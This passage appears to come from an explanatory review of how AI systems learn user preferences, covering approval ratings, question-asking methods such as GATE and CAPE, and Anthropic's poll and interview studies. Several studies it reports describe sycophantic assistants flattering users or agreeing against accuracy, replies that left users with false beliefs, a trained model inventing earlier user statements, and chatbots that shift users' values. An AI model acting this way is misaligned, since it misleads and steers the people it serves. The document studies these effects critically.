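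The share of thumbs-ups was well below average in conversations with signs that users had actually acted against their values or adopted value judgements that were not their own. This is partly because the researchers often identified such cases from expressions of regret. But conversations with signs that users had adopted false beliefs still scored above average. Most of these users went on believing what Claude had told them, so they had no reason to complain.

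This is evidence that approval can fail to reflect people's interests when they don't notice a problem. It does not show that users preferred the disempowering replies to better ones, because Sharma and colleagues could not observe how the same people would have rated an alternative. The ratings also applied to whole conversations. Many of the flagged conversations were long, and people who disliked the replies may have left early without giving a rating.

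The classification also requires judging someone's interests from a single conversation. A user who asks Claude to write a difficult message may know exactly what they want to say and be glad of the help. Sharma and colleagues accept that the results could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. The classifier's ratings were within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a one-level difference can still mean rating a "mild" case as "moderate".

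High approval for disempowering replies does not automatically carry over into training. The researchers tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts, and the reward model scored them. Selecting the highest-scoring replies did not much change the rate of disempowering replies on these prompts.

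A controlled experiment can provide the comparison that conversation records lack. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned people to one of four versions of a GPT-5.4-mini assistant. One version had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. In one study, 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week. In another, 198 got feedback on emails they had written.

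Participants rated the accuracy-focused version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the standard version. But in a separate benchmark, where a simulated user repeatedly pushed the assistant towards wrong answers, the accuracy-focused version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the standard version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

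These ratings may not contradict PRISM's written answers, in which truthfulness was the most common wish. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions that their participants never saw. The question of a four-day week has no factually correct answer, and people could want true information but dislike an assistant that keeps challenging their opinions. In the email task, the accuracy-focused version did not lead to significantly better emails, so participants had little reason to value it more.

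The strongly sycophantic version earned no more approval than the standard one, which counts somewhat against the idea that users reward flattery without limit. But the standard version was already fairly sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, so extra agreement may have made little difference. With only about 50 people per version, each study may also have been too small to detect a modest difference.

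### The same clicks, different goals

Feeds and chatbots share the identification problem, in which different goals can produce the same behaviour if people make different kinds of error. In the table of invented platforms, visits of eight items were consistent with a net benefit of 8, 4 or 2. Nobody can tell from visit length alone which figure is right, however many visits the platform records.

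Ratings of chatbot replies work the same way. Suppose users choose a flattering reply over a frank one 75% of the time, which the Bradley–Terry model turns into a reward difference of about 1.1. Developers usually read the whole 1.1 as a preference. But flattery may also make people click in the moment, whatever they want from the assistant. A simple way to allow for this is to split the difference into two parts:

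reward difference in favour of the flattering reply = how much more users want it + how strongly flattery sways the click

If flattery has no sway, users want the flattering reply by 1.1. If its sway is 1.1, they are indifferent. If its sway is 2, they want the frank reply by 0.9, and a system trained on their clicks will learn the opposite of their intent. In all three cases, users would be expected to choose the flattering reply 75% of the time. More ratings would estimate the total more precisely but would not show how much of it comes from flattery's sway and how much from what users want.

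Ratings can also understate how much users want supportive replies. A user might click thumbs-down on a supportive reply because they think they ought to prefer criticism, in which case the true preference for support would be larger than 1.1. A developer who assumes that agreeable replies are overrated and lowers their scores may override what some people want.

To separate what users want from the errors in their behaviour, developers need measurements in which the errors differ but the goal stays the same. They could ask people to rate a reply again a week later, or ask directly whether it was what they wanted. Survey answers also contain errors, but these may differ from the errors in clicks, and a conflict between the two would at least show that something needs explaining.

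Each approach still relies on an assumption about which response to trust. OpenAI's plan to emphasise long-term satisfaction assumes that people judge a reply more accurately after seeing its results. This is plausible for advice about a business or a message to a former partner, where the user eventually learns the outcome. Long-term ratings would help less with the users in Anthropic's data who came to believe in a conspiracy, since those who still believed it a month later would probably give the same thumbs-up.

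## Language models that ask the user questions

When the same behaviour fits several goals, a system can ask the user which one is right. A survey designer has to write every question before seeing any answers, but a language model can base each question on the user's last answer. If a user wants concise replies, for example, the model can ask whether they would accept replies without sources. These conversations help a system act for one person, whereas research interviews aim to describe a whole population.

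### GATE: using a conversation as the specification

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, named this approach generative active task elicitation (GATE). It has three steps:

1. A language model reads a short description of the task and asks the user a question. It then uses the conversation so far to write the next one.
2. The transcript becomes the specification, in place of written instructions or a set of labelled examples.
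3. A language model reads the transcript and predicts what the user would decide in new cases.

The questions should reveal what people leave out of their instructions. Someone who says they like articles about tennis may follow the professional circuit or want to improve their own serve, and a few sample articles might not show which.

Li and colleagues tested three kinds of question. The model could invent an example for the user to judge, such as an article about fusion cuisine. It could ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the user enjoys reading about health. Or it could ask an open-ended question, such as what hobbies the user has and why they enjoy them.

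The experiment had 388 participants, who spent up to five minutes on one elicitation method. GPT-4, in its June 2023 version, wrote the questions and made the predictions. There were three tasks:

- which online articles the participant would like to read
- when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread
- which email addresses a website should accept

Participants then made yes-or-no decisions about new cases, and GPT-4 separately predicted them. Its score was the probability it gave to the participant's actual answer, so a wrong prediction scored higher if it was less confident. For example, if GPT-4 gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the participant said yes and 0.2 when they said no.

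*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* reports that GATE did better than a short written description of the participant's preferences in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten on a second measure that also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions in every task, although the groups in the bread task were too small to establish a difference. The researchers could compare GATE with labelled examples only for articles, because the other tasks had no large pool of examples to label. In that task, open-ended questions in particular did significantly better than asking people to judge existing articles.

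Participants also rated how mentally demanding the process was. They generally found answering questions no harder than writing a description, and often easier.

Six wins out of ten is a modest record, especially with only 20 to 30 people per method in each task. The clearest argument for asking questions is that written descriptions can fail. In the email task, GPT-4 made slightly worse predictions with a participant's description than with no information about the participant. The difference may be noise, but some descriptions contradicted their writers' later decisions. One participant wrote that addresses should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. A question about a specific address could have revealed the exception.

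GATE introduced the approach, but it doesn't show how well the approach works with current models. Li and colleagues let the model choose its questions, telling it to ask something informative but easy to answer. They did not calculate which question would reveal the most.

### Choosing the most informative question

The usual way to make that calculation is expected information gain, which *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces to a 1956 paper by Dennis Lindley. It compares how uncertain the system is about the user before a question with how uncertain it expects to be afterwards:

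expected information gain = *H*(user type) − sum over possible answers of [probability of the answer × *H*(user type, given that answer)]

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a set of possibilities with probabilities *p*, it is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p*. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, and four have 2 bits.

Suppose there are four equally likely types of user, who want either short or long answers, with or without sources. The system starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about the user's type and can ask one of two questions.

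| Question | How it splits the types | Average uncertainty left | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you want short answers or long ones?" | Two and two | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| "Do you want long answers with sources?" | Three and one | ¾ × log₂ 3 ≈ 1.19 bits | About 0.81 bits |

A "yes" to the second question would identify the user's type immediately. But there is a three-in-four chance of a "no", which would leave three types to tell apart.

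These figures assume that everyone answers accurately. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives an equivalent definition of the gain as how much knowing the user's type would reduce uncertainty about the answer, which makes the effect of errors easier to see. If 10% of people answered the first question wrongly, its gain would fall to about 0.53 bits, well below the gain from the second question if everyone answered that one accurately. If everyone answered at random, the gain would be zero.

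A system that always picked the question with the least predictable answer would tend to ask about things on which users have no real opinion, because users answer those questions at random and random answers are the hardest to predict.

Even the correct formula measures only the information gained from the next answer. Asking whether the user has an old email to share reveals little about their taste, but reading the email could settle several questions at once. A system that always picks the question with the largest immediate gain might never ask for the email.

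The formula also needs probabilities for the types and answers. A language model can estimate them, but according to *BED-LLM* (2025), a central difficulty is making the calculated gain match the model's actual uncertainty after it receives an answer.

In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained a model to ask good questions without this calculation. They took complete profiles of people's taste in films, sorted the details from general to specific, and removed them one at a time, starting with the most specific. The model learned to ask for the next missing detail, so it asked about genres before directors. They tested it on simulated users, so the results don't show whether real people would find the questions easy to answer.

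### Learning from what other people prefer

A system can ask fewer questions if it knows which preferences tend to go together. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, built a system called CAPE on this idea. CAPE first learns these patterns from many people's complete preference profiles, for example that people who dislike a conversational tone often want formal definitions. It then asks a new user about the preference with the highest expected information gain, updates its estimates of all the others and repeats. Finally, it predicts the user's full profile, including preferences it never asked about, and passes the profile to GPT-4.1, which writes the answer.

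Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems. Each problem had 15 possible preferences, but a typical user cared about only two to four of them. The systems could ask five questions. A language model judged how well each answer fitted the user. On its scale, a generic answer scored 0 and an answer written with the user's full profile scored 100.

| Method | Questions asked | Average score |
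|---|---|---|
| Instructing a small language model to ask informative questions | 5 | 25.3 |
| Training the same model to ask through reinforcement learning | 5 | 68.5 |
| Assuming the user has the average preferences | 0 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 5 | 80.8 |

CAPE scored 12 points higher than the model trained with reinforcement learning, which is the comparison Bose and colleagues emphasise. Its five questions added only about five points, though, because assuming average preferences scored 75.5 without asking the user anything. Similarly, in the follow-up to PRISM, learning what people in general like helped more than adapting to individuals.

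Choosing the questions carefully also made little difference. The questions CAPE chose closed 24% of the gap between using average preferences and using the full profile, while random questions closed 21%. Choosing carefully saved the user roughly one question. Most of the benefit came from knowing how preferences are related, which made even the answer to a random question useful.

The two language models in the table had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but larger models have had trouble too. Bose and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which 29% of leading models' attempts to elicit preferences produced an answer that fitted the user worse than a generic one.

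All the users in the CAPE experiment were simulated. They answered briefly and consistently, which real people may not do. When the researchers tried simulated users who elaborated on their answers, the model trained with reinforcement learning began to make up earlier statements by the user. The simulated users went along with these inventions, though a real person would probably have objected.

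CAPE also needs complete profiles to learn from. Someone has to ask many people about every preference, probably in a long survey, before the system can ask a new user about only five.

### When the typical preference is the wrong guess

The CAPE experiment included no penalty for asking its five questions, although users may find them annoying. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the trade-off between asking and guessing that includes a penalty for each question.

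In the model, a user has *n* yes-or-no preferences about a result, such as which sights to include in a travel plan. The system asks about *k* of them and guesses the rest, getting *B* wrong:

benefit to the user = *n* − *k* − *B*

One question therefore burdens the user as much as one wrong guess. Each user belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes, such as one that prefers museums and one that prefers restaurants. On each preference, the user differs from their group with probability *p*. The system knows *p* and the size of each group, but not which group the user belongs to.

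Suppose there are ten preferences, *p* is 10%, and 90% of users are in the larger group. The formula gives these average benefits:

| Users | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group (90%) | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| Smaller group (10%) | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Everyone | 8.2 | 7.0 |

If the system asks nothing, it does best to assume that everyone has the larger group's tastes, but it then gets nine out of ten preferences wrong for people in the smaller group. Two questions would help those people a lot but annoy the other 90% for little benefit. This would lower the average benefit, so a system designed to maximise that average would ask nothing. A single question would not help either, because one unusual answer only raises the chance that the user is in the smaller group to 50%.

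Developers can instead give extra weight to the users who benefit least. Park and colleagues tested this with 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each person's top two as liked and treating each question as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess. Asking about four kinds gave the highest average benefit. The best number rose to nine when the users who benefit least got much more weight, and to all ten when they got even more.

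Giving more weight to equality does not always justify asking more questions. In the two-group model, some users are so unusual that every guess about them is wrong. Each question spares them one wrong guess but is an equal burden to answer, so their net benefit is zero however many questions the system asks. A system that gives weight only to these users therefore gains nothing by asking more.

The model assumes questions are equally tiresome for everyone and that the system has exact figures for how common each set of tastes is. It also leaves out conversations in which the user corrects a first draft. Correcting a draft may often take less effort than answering questions in advance, especially for people who find it easier to recognise what they want than to describe it.

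### People who have no preference to extract

All these methods assume that users know what they want and can say so if asked. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that people new to a subject often can't. Someone buying their first pair of hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth, which affects what terrain they can safely walk on. If an AI shopping assistant asks how deep the lugs should be, the buyer can only guess.

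Saracay and colleagues borrow a distinction from economics between three kinds of product feature:

- **Search features**, such as price, which people can give a preference for when asked.
- **Experience features**, such as whether a film builds tension slowly, which people can judge only after seeing examples.
- **Credence features**, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell, which people need someone to explain.

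To test whether ordinary buyers need this help, the researchers asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant asked for help at least once, even though 28% said they were very familiar with sweaters. Participants went on to give a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

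The requests are good evidence that questions alone are not enough, even for a familiar product. The later answers are weaker evidence that the help created real preferences, because the researchers counted any written preference. Someone who has just read an explanation of fabrics may feel obliged to choose one.

Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a benchmark in which AI agents help simulated shoppers find clothes, films and books. Each shopper has a hidden target, an item that a real person bought or rated highly. The agent talks with the shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, using only the preferences they have formed by then. The agent succeeds if the shopper picks the target.

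Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received all the shopper's preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to learn them through conversation. In the conversational setting, no model scored above 56% in any of the three product categories.

Shoppers' lack of knowledge explained only part of GPT-5.2's failures. It succeeded 57.0% of the time with shoppers who could answer a question about any feature, but 27.7% of the time with those who needed examples or explanations for some features.

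None of the five tested models regularly offered explanations. GPT-5.2 typically asked nine questions per conversation, and used a fifth of its questions to ask shoppers to confirm something they had already said. The models showed examples but often described them incompletely. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1-mini's descriptions with ones that listed every feature, the model's success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

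The exact scores depend on some odd rules. For example, the benchmark treats a book's author as a credence feature for every simulated reader, so a reader can't name a favourite author until the agent has explained something about authors. The software that interpreted the agents' questions was only 74% accurate, so some good questions may have earned no credit. Newer models may also do better.

A bigger limitation is that each simulated shopper has a hidden target and preferences that are fixed before the conversation starts, even though Saracay and colleagues describe preferences as something people construct. An agent's explanation can reveal those preferences but can't talk a shopper into wanting the wrong sweater, so CoShop can't distinguish an agent that helps people form preferences from one that steers them.

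### When help becomes steering

Real people have no hidden target set in advance, so if they form a preference during the conversation, the model's questions can influence it.

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes using dialogue to help people reflect on their values and turn them into specific preferences. It cites consumer research in which thinking about trade-offs made people's stated preferences more stable. But a stable preference could still depend on which trade-offs the language model mentioned.

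Examples can also limit what people ask for. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) showed ten people AI-generated screens for tasks such as planning an event, and asked what they would change. The participants suggested 332 changes, so having something to react to helped. But several found it hard to imagine alternatives to a design that looked finished, and one said that after seeing it, "nothing better comes to mind".

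Conversations can influence people even when the model is told to be neutral. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 Americans to write advice about other people's dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner prefers to stay. Before writing one piece of advice, 150 of them discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the models to help people think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written list of considerations.

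In a questionnaire immediately afterwards, the people who had talked to a model now gave more weight to personal interests, such as success, relative to concern for others and for tradition. Compared with the readers, they had shifted by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model. The difference had almost disappeared after the next task, which nobody discussed with an AI system.

A temporary shift may do the user little lasting harm, but it is a problem for elicitation because the system records what people say while the shift lasts. The conversations may have drawn attention to interests people had wrongly ignored, so the study doesn't show that the shift was a mistake. Participants' opinions of the model did not predict how much they shifted, so satisfaction ratings would probably not reveal the influence.

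Li and colleagues looked for a similar effect in GATE and found none. For each test case, about the same share of people said yes after answering the model's questions as after writing a description. But the groups were so small that this comparison could easily miss a modest shift, and it would also miss opposite shifts that cancelled out.

The check was important because participants made their test decisions after the conversation. If the questions had steered them towards more predictable decisions, GATE would have scored higher. Steering can raise the score on a held-out prediction test, so researchers need to check for it separately.

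Questions can also change how people treat an AI's output. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people AI recommendations for three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke a requirement shown on the screen. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences for each decision, and the assistant used their answers.

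Participants who had answered questions felt better understood, but they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They also accepted more of the correct ones, which is reasonable because these matched their preferences. The faulty ones did too, which may explain part of the difference. But participants who had answered questions were more likely to accept a fault in a part of the plan that the questions had covered (60%) than in other parts (43%). Feeling heard on a topic may have made them less careful about checking it. Accepting a recommendation therefore doesn't prove that the questions worked.

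Useful information often changes what people want, so a changed preference isn't enough to distinguish steering from help. An assistant that explains tread depth gives a new hiker a reason to prefer one boot over another. If it explains only the features where the shop's brand does well, everything it says may still be true, but the hiker would probably object on learning how it chose what to explain. One test is whether people keep the preference after they learn what the conversation left out.

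Developers can also test for steering without deciding which preference is right. They could randomly assign similar users to different orders of questions or different sets of relevant examples, then ask for the same decisions a week later. If the decisions depended heavily on the assigned version, the system would be recording its own influence along with the users' intent. This test needs real people, because simulated users with fixed preferences, like those in CoShop and the CAPE experiment, would pass automatically if they answered accurately.

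## A poll of 52,000 Americans and interviews with 81,000 Claude users

Researchers can also study a whole population by having a language model ask follow-up questions. In late 2025, Anthropic had its chatbot, Claude, interview users around the world about what they wanted from AI. In the same weeks, the polling company YouGov asked Americans closed questions on the subject for Anthropic.

In the poll, 48% of people put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI. In the interviews, the largest group wanted help to do better work. The poll used a list and the interviews were conversations, but the two studies differed in almost every other way too, so the format may not explain the different results.

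### How the poll worked

The poll is the first wave of the Anthropic Public Record, a survey that Anthropic (2026) plans to repeat. YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025. It aimed for about 1,000 people in most states, with quotas for age, gender, education, and race or ethnicity. The published percentages give more weight to people from groups underrepresented in the sample, to match census figures.

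Sampling the states almost equally makes it possible to compare them, but it costs some national precision, because each Californian has to stand for many more people than each Alaskan. For a result near 50%, a simple random sample has this margin of error:

margin of error = 0.98 / √(number of people)

A simple random sample of 51,993 people would have a margin of error of 0.43 percentage points. The poll's stated margin is 0.6 points, which matches a simple random sample of about 27,000 people. That is still far more people than a national poll needs.

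The poll measured hopes by asking people to choose their top three from a list of 17, which included curing diseases such as cancer, helping people with disabilities, making life easier and reducing loneliness. If everyone had chosen at random, about 18% (3 divided by 17) would have picked each item. In the poll, 48% picked curing diseases, far more than chance would produce, and 23% picked making life easier, only slightly more.

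To report their fears, people marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated their worry on a five-point scale. The harms ranged from job loss and surveillance to AI "going rogue". Anthropic counted everyone above the lowest point of the scale as worried, so the 64% it counted as worried about job loss include people who were only somewhat worried.

### How the interviews worked

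Anthropic Interviewer is a version of Claude instructed to conduct research interviews. Anthropic (2025) describes three stages. Claude first drafts an interview plan from the researchers' goals, and the researchers edit it. Claude then holds a 10-to-15-minute text conversation with each participant. Finally, Claude helps the researchers find themes and quotations in the transcripts.

After a trial with 1,250 professionals, Anthropic invited Claude users to take part in interviews during one week in December 2025. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports on interviews in 70 languages with 80,508 people from 159 countries.

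One participant saved the conversation and published it as *anthropic research subject #80,508*. Claude asked about five main subjects:

1. the last thing the participant had used a chatbot for
2. what they would have AI help with if they could wave a magic wand
3. a time when AI had taken a step towards that vision
4. ways of developing AI that would go against the vision or the participant's values
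5. anything else they wanted to add

Between these questions, Claude asked follow-ups based on the participant's answers.

Other Claude-based programs then sorted the transcripts into categories. They assigned each person one main hope from a set of nine, but recorded every concern the person had raised. They also recorded the person's occupation, if mentioned, and rated their overall attitude to AI.

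### The results side by side

The four most common hopes in each study barely overlap.

| Poll: in people's top three | | Interviews: main hope | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curing diseases | 48% | Professional excellence | 18.8% |
| Helping people with disabilities | 36% | Personal transformation | 13.7% |
| Making technological progress | 23% | Life management | 13.5% |
| Making life easier | 23% | Time freedom | 11.1% |

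"Professional excellence" means handing routine tasks to AI to concentrate on more valuable work. Curing diseases would mostly fall under "societal transformation", the main hope of 9.4% of interviewees. That category also covers poverty, climate change and education, so fewer than one interviewee in ten had curing diseases in general as their main hope.

The fears are easier to match, although the categories still differ slightly.

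| Fear | Poll: at least somewhat worried | Interviews: raised the concern |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss (interviews: jobs and the economy) | 64% | 22.3% |
| Losing the ability to think for oneself | 56% | 16.3% |
| Misinformation | 52% | 13.6% |

Unreliability was the most common concern in the interviews, at 26.7%, but it was not among the five most common fears in the poll. This may be because people who regularly use a chatbot have experienced its mistakes.

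### Why format alone cannot explain the gap

The poll asked about hopes for AI in general, but the interviewer asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Someone who thinks a cure for cancer would be the best result of AI could still answer the interviewer by asking for help with paperwork. Interviewees had also just described the last thing they used a chatbot for, which was probably a practical task.

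The counting rules widened the gap, because the poll could count more than one hope per person and the interviews counted only the main one. Suppose everyone's first hope was to do better work and their second was to cure diseases. The poll would report 100% for both, while the interviews would report 100% for better work and zero for curing diseases.

Different counting rules can produce quite different figures from the same interviews. When Claude classified people's answers to the question about concerns, it found that 26.7% had raised unreliability. In a separate analysis of the same conversations, it found that 37% had discussed unreliability as a harm anywhere in the interview.

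The published figures on job loss allow a rough check on how much it matters who was asked. In the poll, 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who did not use AI at all. Among interviewees in North America, 24.6% raised jobs and the economy. Comparing the daily users with the North American interviewees reduces the gap between the poll and the interviews from 42 percentage points to 29. Part of the remaining gap may also come from who took part, because people who use AI daily at work still differ from Claude users who volunteer for an interview.

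Prompting probably explains much of the rest. Everyone who took the poll saw the words "job loss" or something similar, while interviewees had to think of the subject themselves. PRISM's sliders and written wishes showed the same contrast. The interviews' 22.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people worry about jobs, and the poll's 64% is a poor estimate of how many have the subject on their minds.

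To isolate the effect of format, researchers would have to draw people from one population and randomly assign them to choose from a list, answer an open-ended question or be interviewed. They would also have to ask all three groups the same question and count the answers by the same rule.

### What the follow-up questions added

Anthropic reports that many interviewees first said they wanted to be more productive, but gave a different goal when Claude asked what that would make possible. People who wanted AI to automate their email turned out to want more time with their families. A worker in Colombia said that AI had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks.

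That reason matters for building a system, because saving time on a task does not guarantee free time. In the interviews, 50% of people mentioned saving time as a benefit, but 18% said AI can create new work or raise expectations. One French freelancer said the ratio of work to rest had not changed. An assistant that answers email faster could do what this person asked without giving them more free time.

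The published transcript shows a condition emerging in the same way. The participant first asked for help with researching, organising and planning side projects. After two follow-up questions, they explained that they wanted to direct the work themselves, like a conductor. They later objected to AI products that rewrite a user's prompt. A developer could act on that objection, but would find it hard to guess if the participant had only ticked "research and planning" on a survey.

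The final coding loses much of this detail. The participant's wish could count as professional excellence, life management or creative expression, but the main results list it under only one.

The follow-ups may also encourage respectable answers. A person asked what they would do with more time may find it easier to mention their children than television. Asking about the purpose of a wish also assumes a deeper wish behind it, but some people who want help with email may simply dislike email.

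The Ohio State experiment on immigration and tariffs is a better test because it compared an AI interviewer with a single fixed question, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" Austin and colleagues found that the AI interviews more than doubled the number of words people wrote. People also gave about 0.75 more reasons for their views on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs. But the AI interviewer could ask up to three follow-up questions. Three fixed questions might have produced some of the same gain, so the experiment doesn't show how much came from adapting the questions to each person.

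### Volunteers who already use Claude

The interviewees had found Claude useful enough to keep an account and were willing to spend 10 minutes or more talking to it about AI. Neither is true of the public as a whole. A larger sample would not correct this, because inviting more people in the same way would attract the same kind of people.

The order of the questions may also have made people's answers more positive. Claude asked first for a hopeful vision, then for an example of progress, and then for concerns. Anthropic acknowledges that people may have dwelt on the positive side or put in less effort by the end.

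This order complicates one of the study's main findings, that hopes and fears go together. For example, people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Anthropic argues that the interview's structure cannot fully explain such links, because it would have made them about equally strong for every subject, but they ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times the expected rate.

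That argument rules out only a uniform effect. The interviewer asked what would go against the vision the person had just described, so someone who had talked about emotional support would think of its dangers. Topics with an obvious matching danger could show stronger links for that reason alone. Asking half the participants about concerns first would have tested this.

### Claude as interviewer and coder

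Participants were talking about AI to an AI system made by the company running the study, so they may have been polite about it or seen the interview as a chance to complain to Anthropic. Anthropic lists this as a limitation in its account of the trial. It also reports that 97.6% of the professionals rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7, and that nearly as many felt the conversation had captured their thoughts. These ratings suggest that the experience was good, but people can feel understood without having described themselves accurately.

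Based on the trial's interviews, 65% of professionals mainly used AI to work with them on tasks, and 35% mainly had it do tasks for them. In Anthropic's records of Claude conversations, people worked with Claude on 47% of tasks and had it do the work for them on 49%. The comparison is loose, because the first figures are shares of people, the second are shares of tasks, and the two groups of people were different. But the gap is consistent with professionals describing their use as more collaborative than it is.

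Claude's manner could also influence the answers. In the published transcript, it called one reply "a powerful image" and another "beautifully articulated". Such praise may keep people talking, but it also shows them what kind of reply the interviewer likes. When the participant described a bad few days after confiding in a chatbot, Claude summarised this as "losing your sense of self", a phrase the participant had not used. Anyone coding the transcript, human or AI, has to keep Claude's phrases separate from the participant's own views.

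The Ohio State experiment suggests that a language model can code individual answers well but is bad at estimating how common each kind of answer is. Austin and colleagues checked 300 labels and found four that were clearly wrong and 16 that were doubtful. But when the model summarised why people supported a path to legal residence, it rated concern for families as highly prevalent and the requirement of a clean criminal record as only moderately prevalent. Counting the individual labels reversed that order, with 48.6% for a clean record and 13.5% for families.

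Anthropic classified each conversation and counted the results, which is the more reliable approach. But choosing one main hope from a conversation that covers several takes more judgement than spotting a reason in a short answer. Having people and another company's model code a sample would show how much the ranking depends on Claude's judgement.

Some of the figures also depend on what people happened to mention. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Claude could infer career stage for only about half the respondents, and 42% gave no clear indication of how AI had affected their productivity. Anthropic recommends confirming these findings with structured surveys that ask about these topics directly.

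### A randomised comparison with human interviewers

A better way to judge an AI interviewer is to compare it with a person doing the same job. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned students in Copenhagen to be interviewed by a trained person or an AI system about asking for help with academic work. Everyone used the same chat window, so the human interviewers typed their questions. The students knew which kind of interviewer they had. The researchers published their analysis of 41 interviews in October 2026.

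The AI system ran on a small language model with 7 billion parameters. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) explains that the researcher writes the main questions in advance, and the system can ask them word for word. The model has more freedom with follow-up questions. This keeps interviews comparable while letting them adapt to each person.

| Average per interview | AI | Human |
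|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Characters written by the student | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Specificity of answers (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Relevance of answers (1 to 5) | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The AI interviews produced 65% more text in about the same time, mainly because the system took 3 seconds to ask its next question and the human interviewers took 39. The differences in the length and specificity of individual answers could be due to chance, but the study was too small to show that AI and human interviewers got equally specific answers. The data are compatible with a human advantage of up to about 0.7 points on the five-point scale.

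More text also doesn't always mean more information. The AI interviewer reached its limit of 44 questions in seven of its 20 interviews, and some of the later questions may have felt repetitive. Five students, all interviewed by the AI, skipped a total of 22 questions. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may feel less awkward. If so, skipping could be an advantage, since people who feel unable to refuse a human interviewer may give an empty answer instead.

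The comparison favours the AI system in some respects. Typing slows people down and removes tone of voice and facial expressions, which help human interviewers build trust. Neither of the human interviewers was an expert. The researchers also discarded four AI interviews from the first day, when the system repeated questions and in one case produced long irrelevant passages. But they used a much weaker model than current commercial ones. The study supports using AI interviewers where the alternative is a text chat with a briefly trained human assistant, but it did not involve Claude or interviews about AI.

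### Whether an interview changes opinions

An interviewer who draws out detailed answers can also change them. The Ohio State experiment tested this by varying whether people answered the closed questions before or after the AI interview, and by including a group with no interview. People who talked to the AI first were 0.35 points more supportive, on a seven-point scale, of letting undocumented immigrants stay. Their answers on tariffs did not change detectably.

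The interview also made people more likely to change an earlier answer. The share who later did so was 13 percentage points higher on immigration and 8 points higher on tariffs among people who answered a closed question and then explained their answer to the AI than among people who only answered closed questions. When the single fixed question replaced the AI, the increases were 6 and 3 points, and the 3-point increase could be due to chance.

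Compared with closed questions alone, the shift towards more extreme answers averaged only 0.064 points on immigration and 0.045 on tariffs, on a measure from −3 to 3. Estimates for the fixed question were similar, so much of the effect may come from explaining an opinion rather than from talking to an AI system.

The AI's instructions may also have contributed. Austin and colleagues told it to find out whether people were open to counter-arguments that might change their thinking. Asking this encourages people to reconsider, so a more neutral interviewer might have had less effect.

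Claude interviewed all 80,508 participants in Anthropic's study, so there is no similar group of people who weren't interviewed to compare them with. Some may have realized during the conversation that they wanted more family time, while others may have settled on that answer because Claude kept asking for a deeper reason.

### Objections from qualitative researchers

Some researchers object to calling such conversations qualitative research at all. Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*, argue that an AI interviewer can collect qualitative data but cannot do qualitative inquiry, which aims to understand what experiences mean to people. They make three main criticisms:

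- An AI interviewer follows fixed instructions, so it cannot respond to the unspoken side of a conversation.
- It has no life history or social position. A person who grew up poor may talk about debt more freely to someone with a similar background.
- It cannot reflect on how its own assumptions affect the interview, as good qualitative researchers try to do and report.

The first criticism is partly right. In the published transcript, Claude adapted its questions and returned to an earlier point that seemed important, so it did more than read from a script. But it worked only with text, so it would have missed a hesitation or a change in tone of voice.

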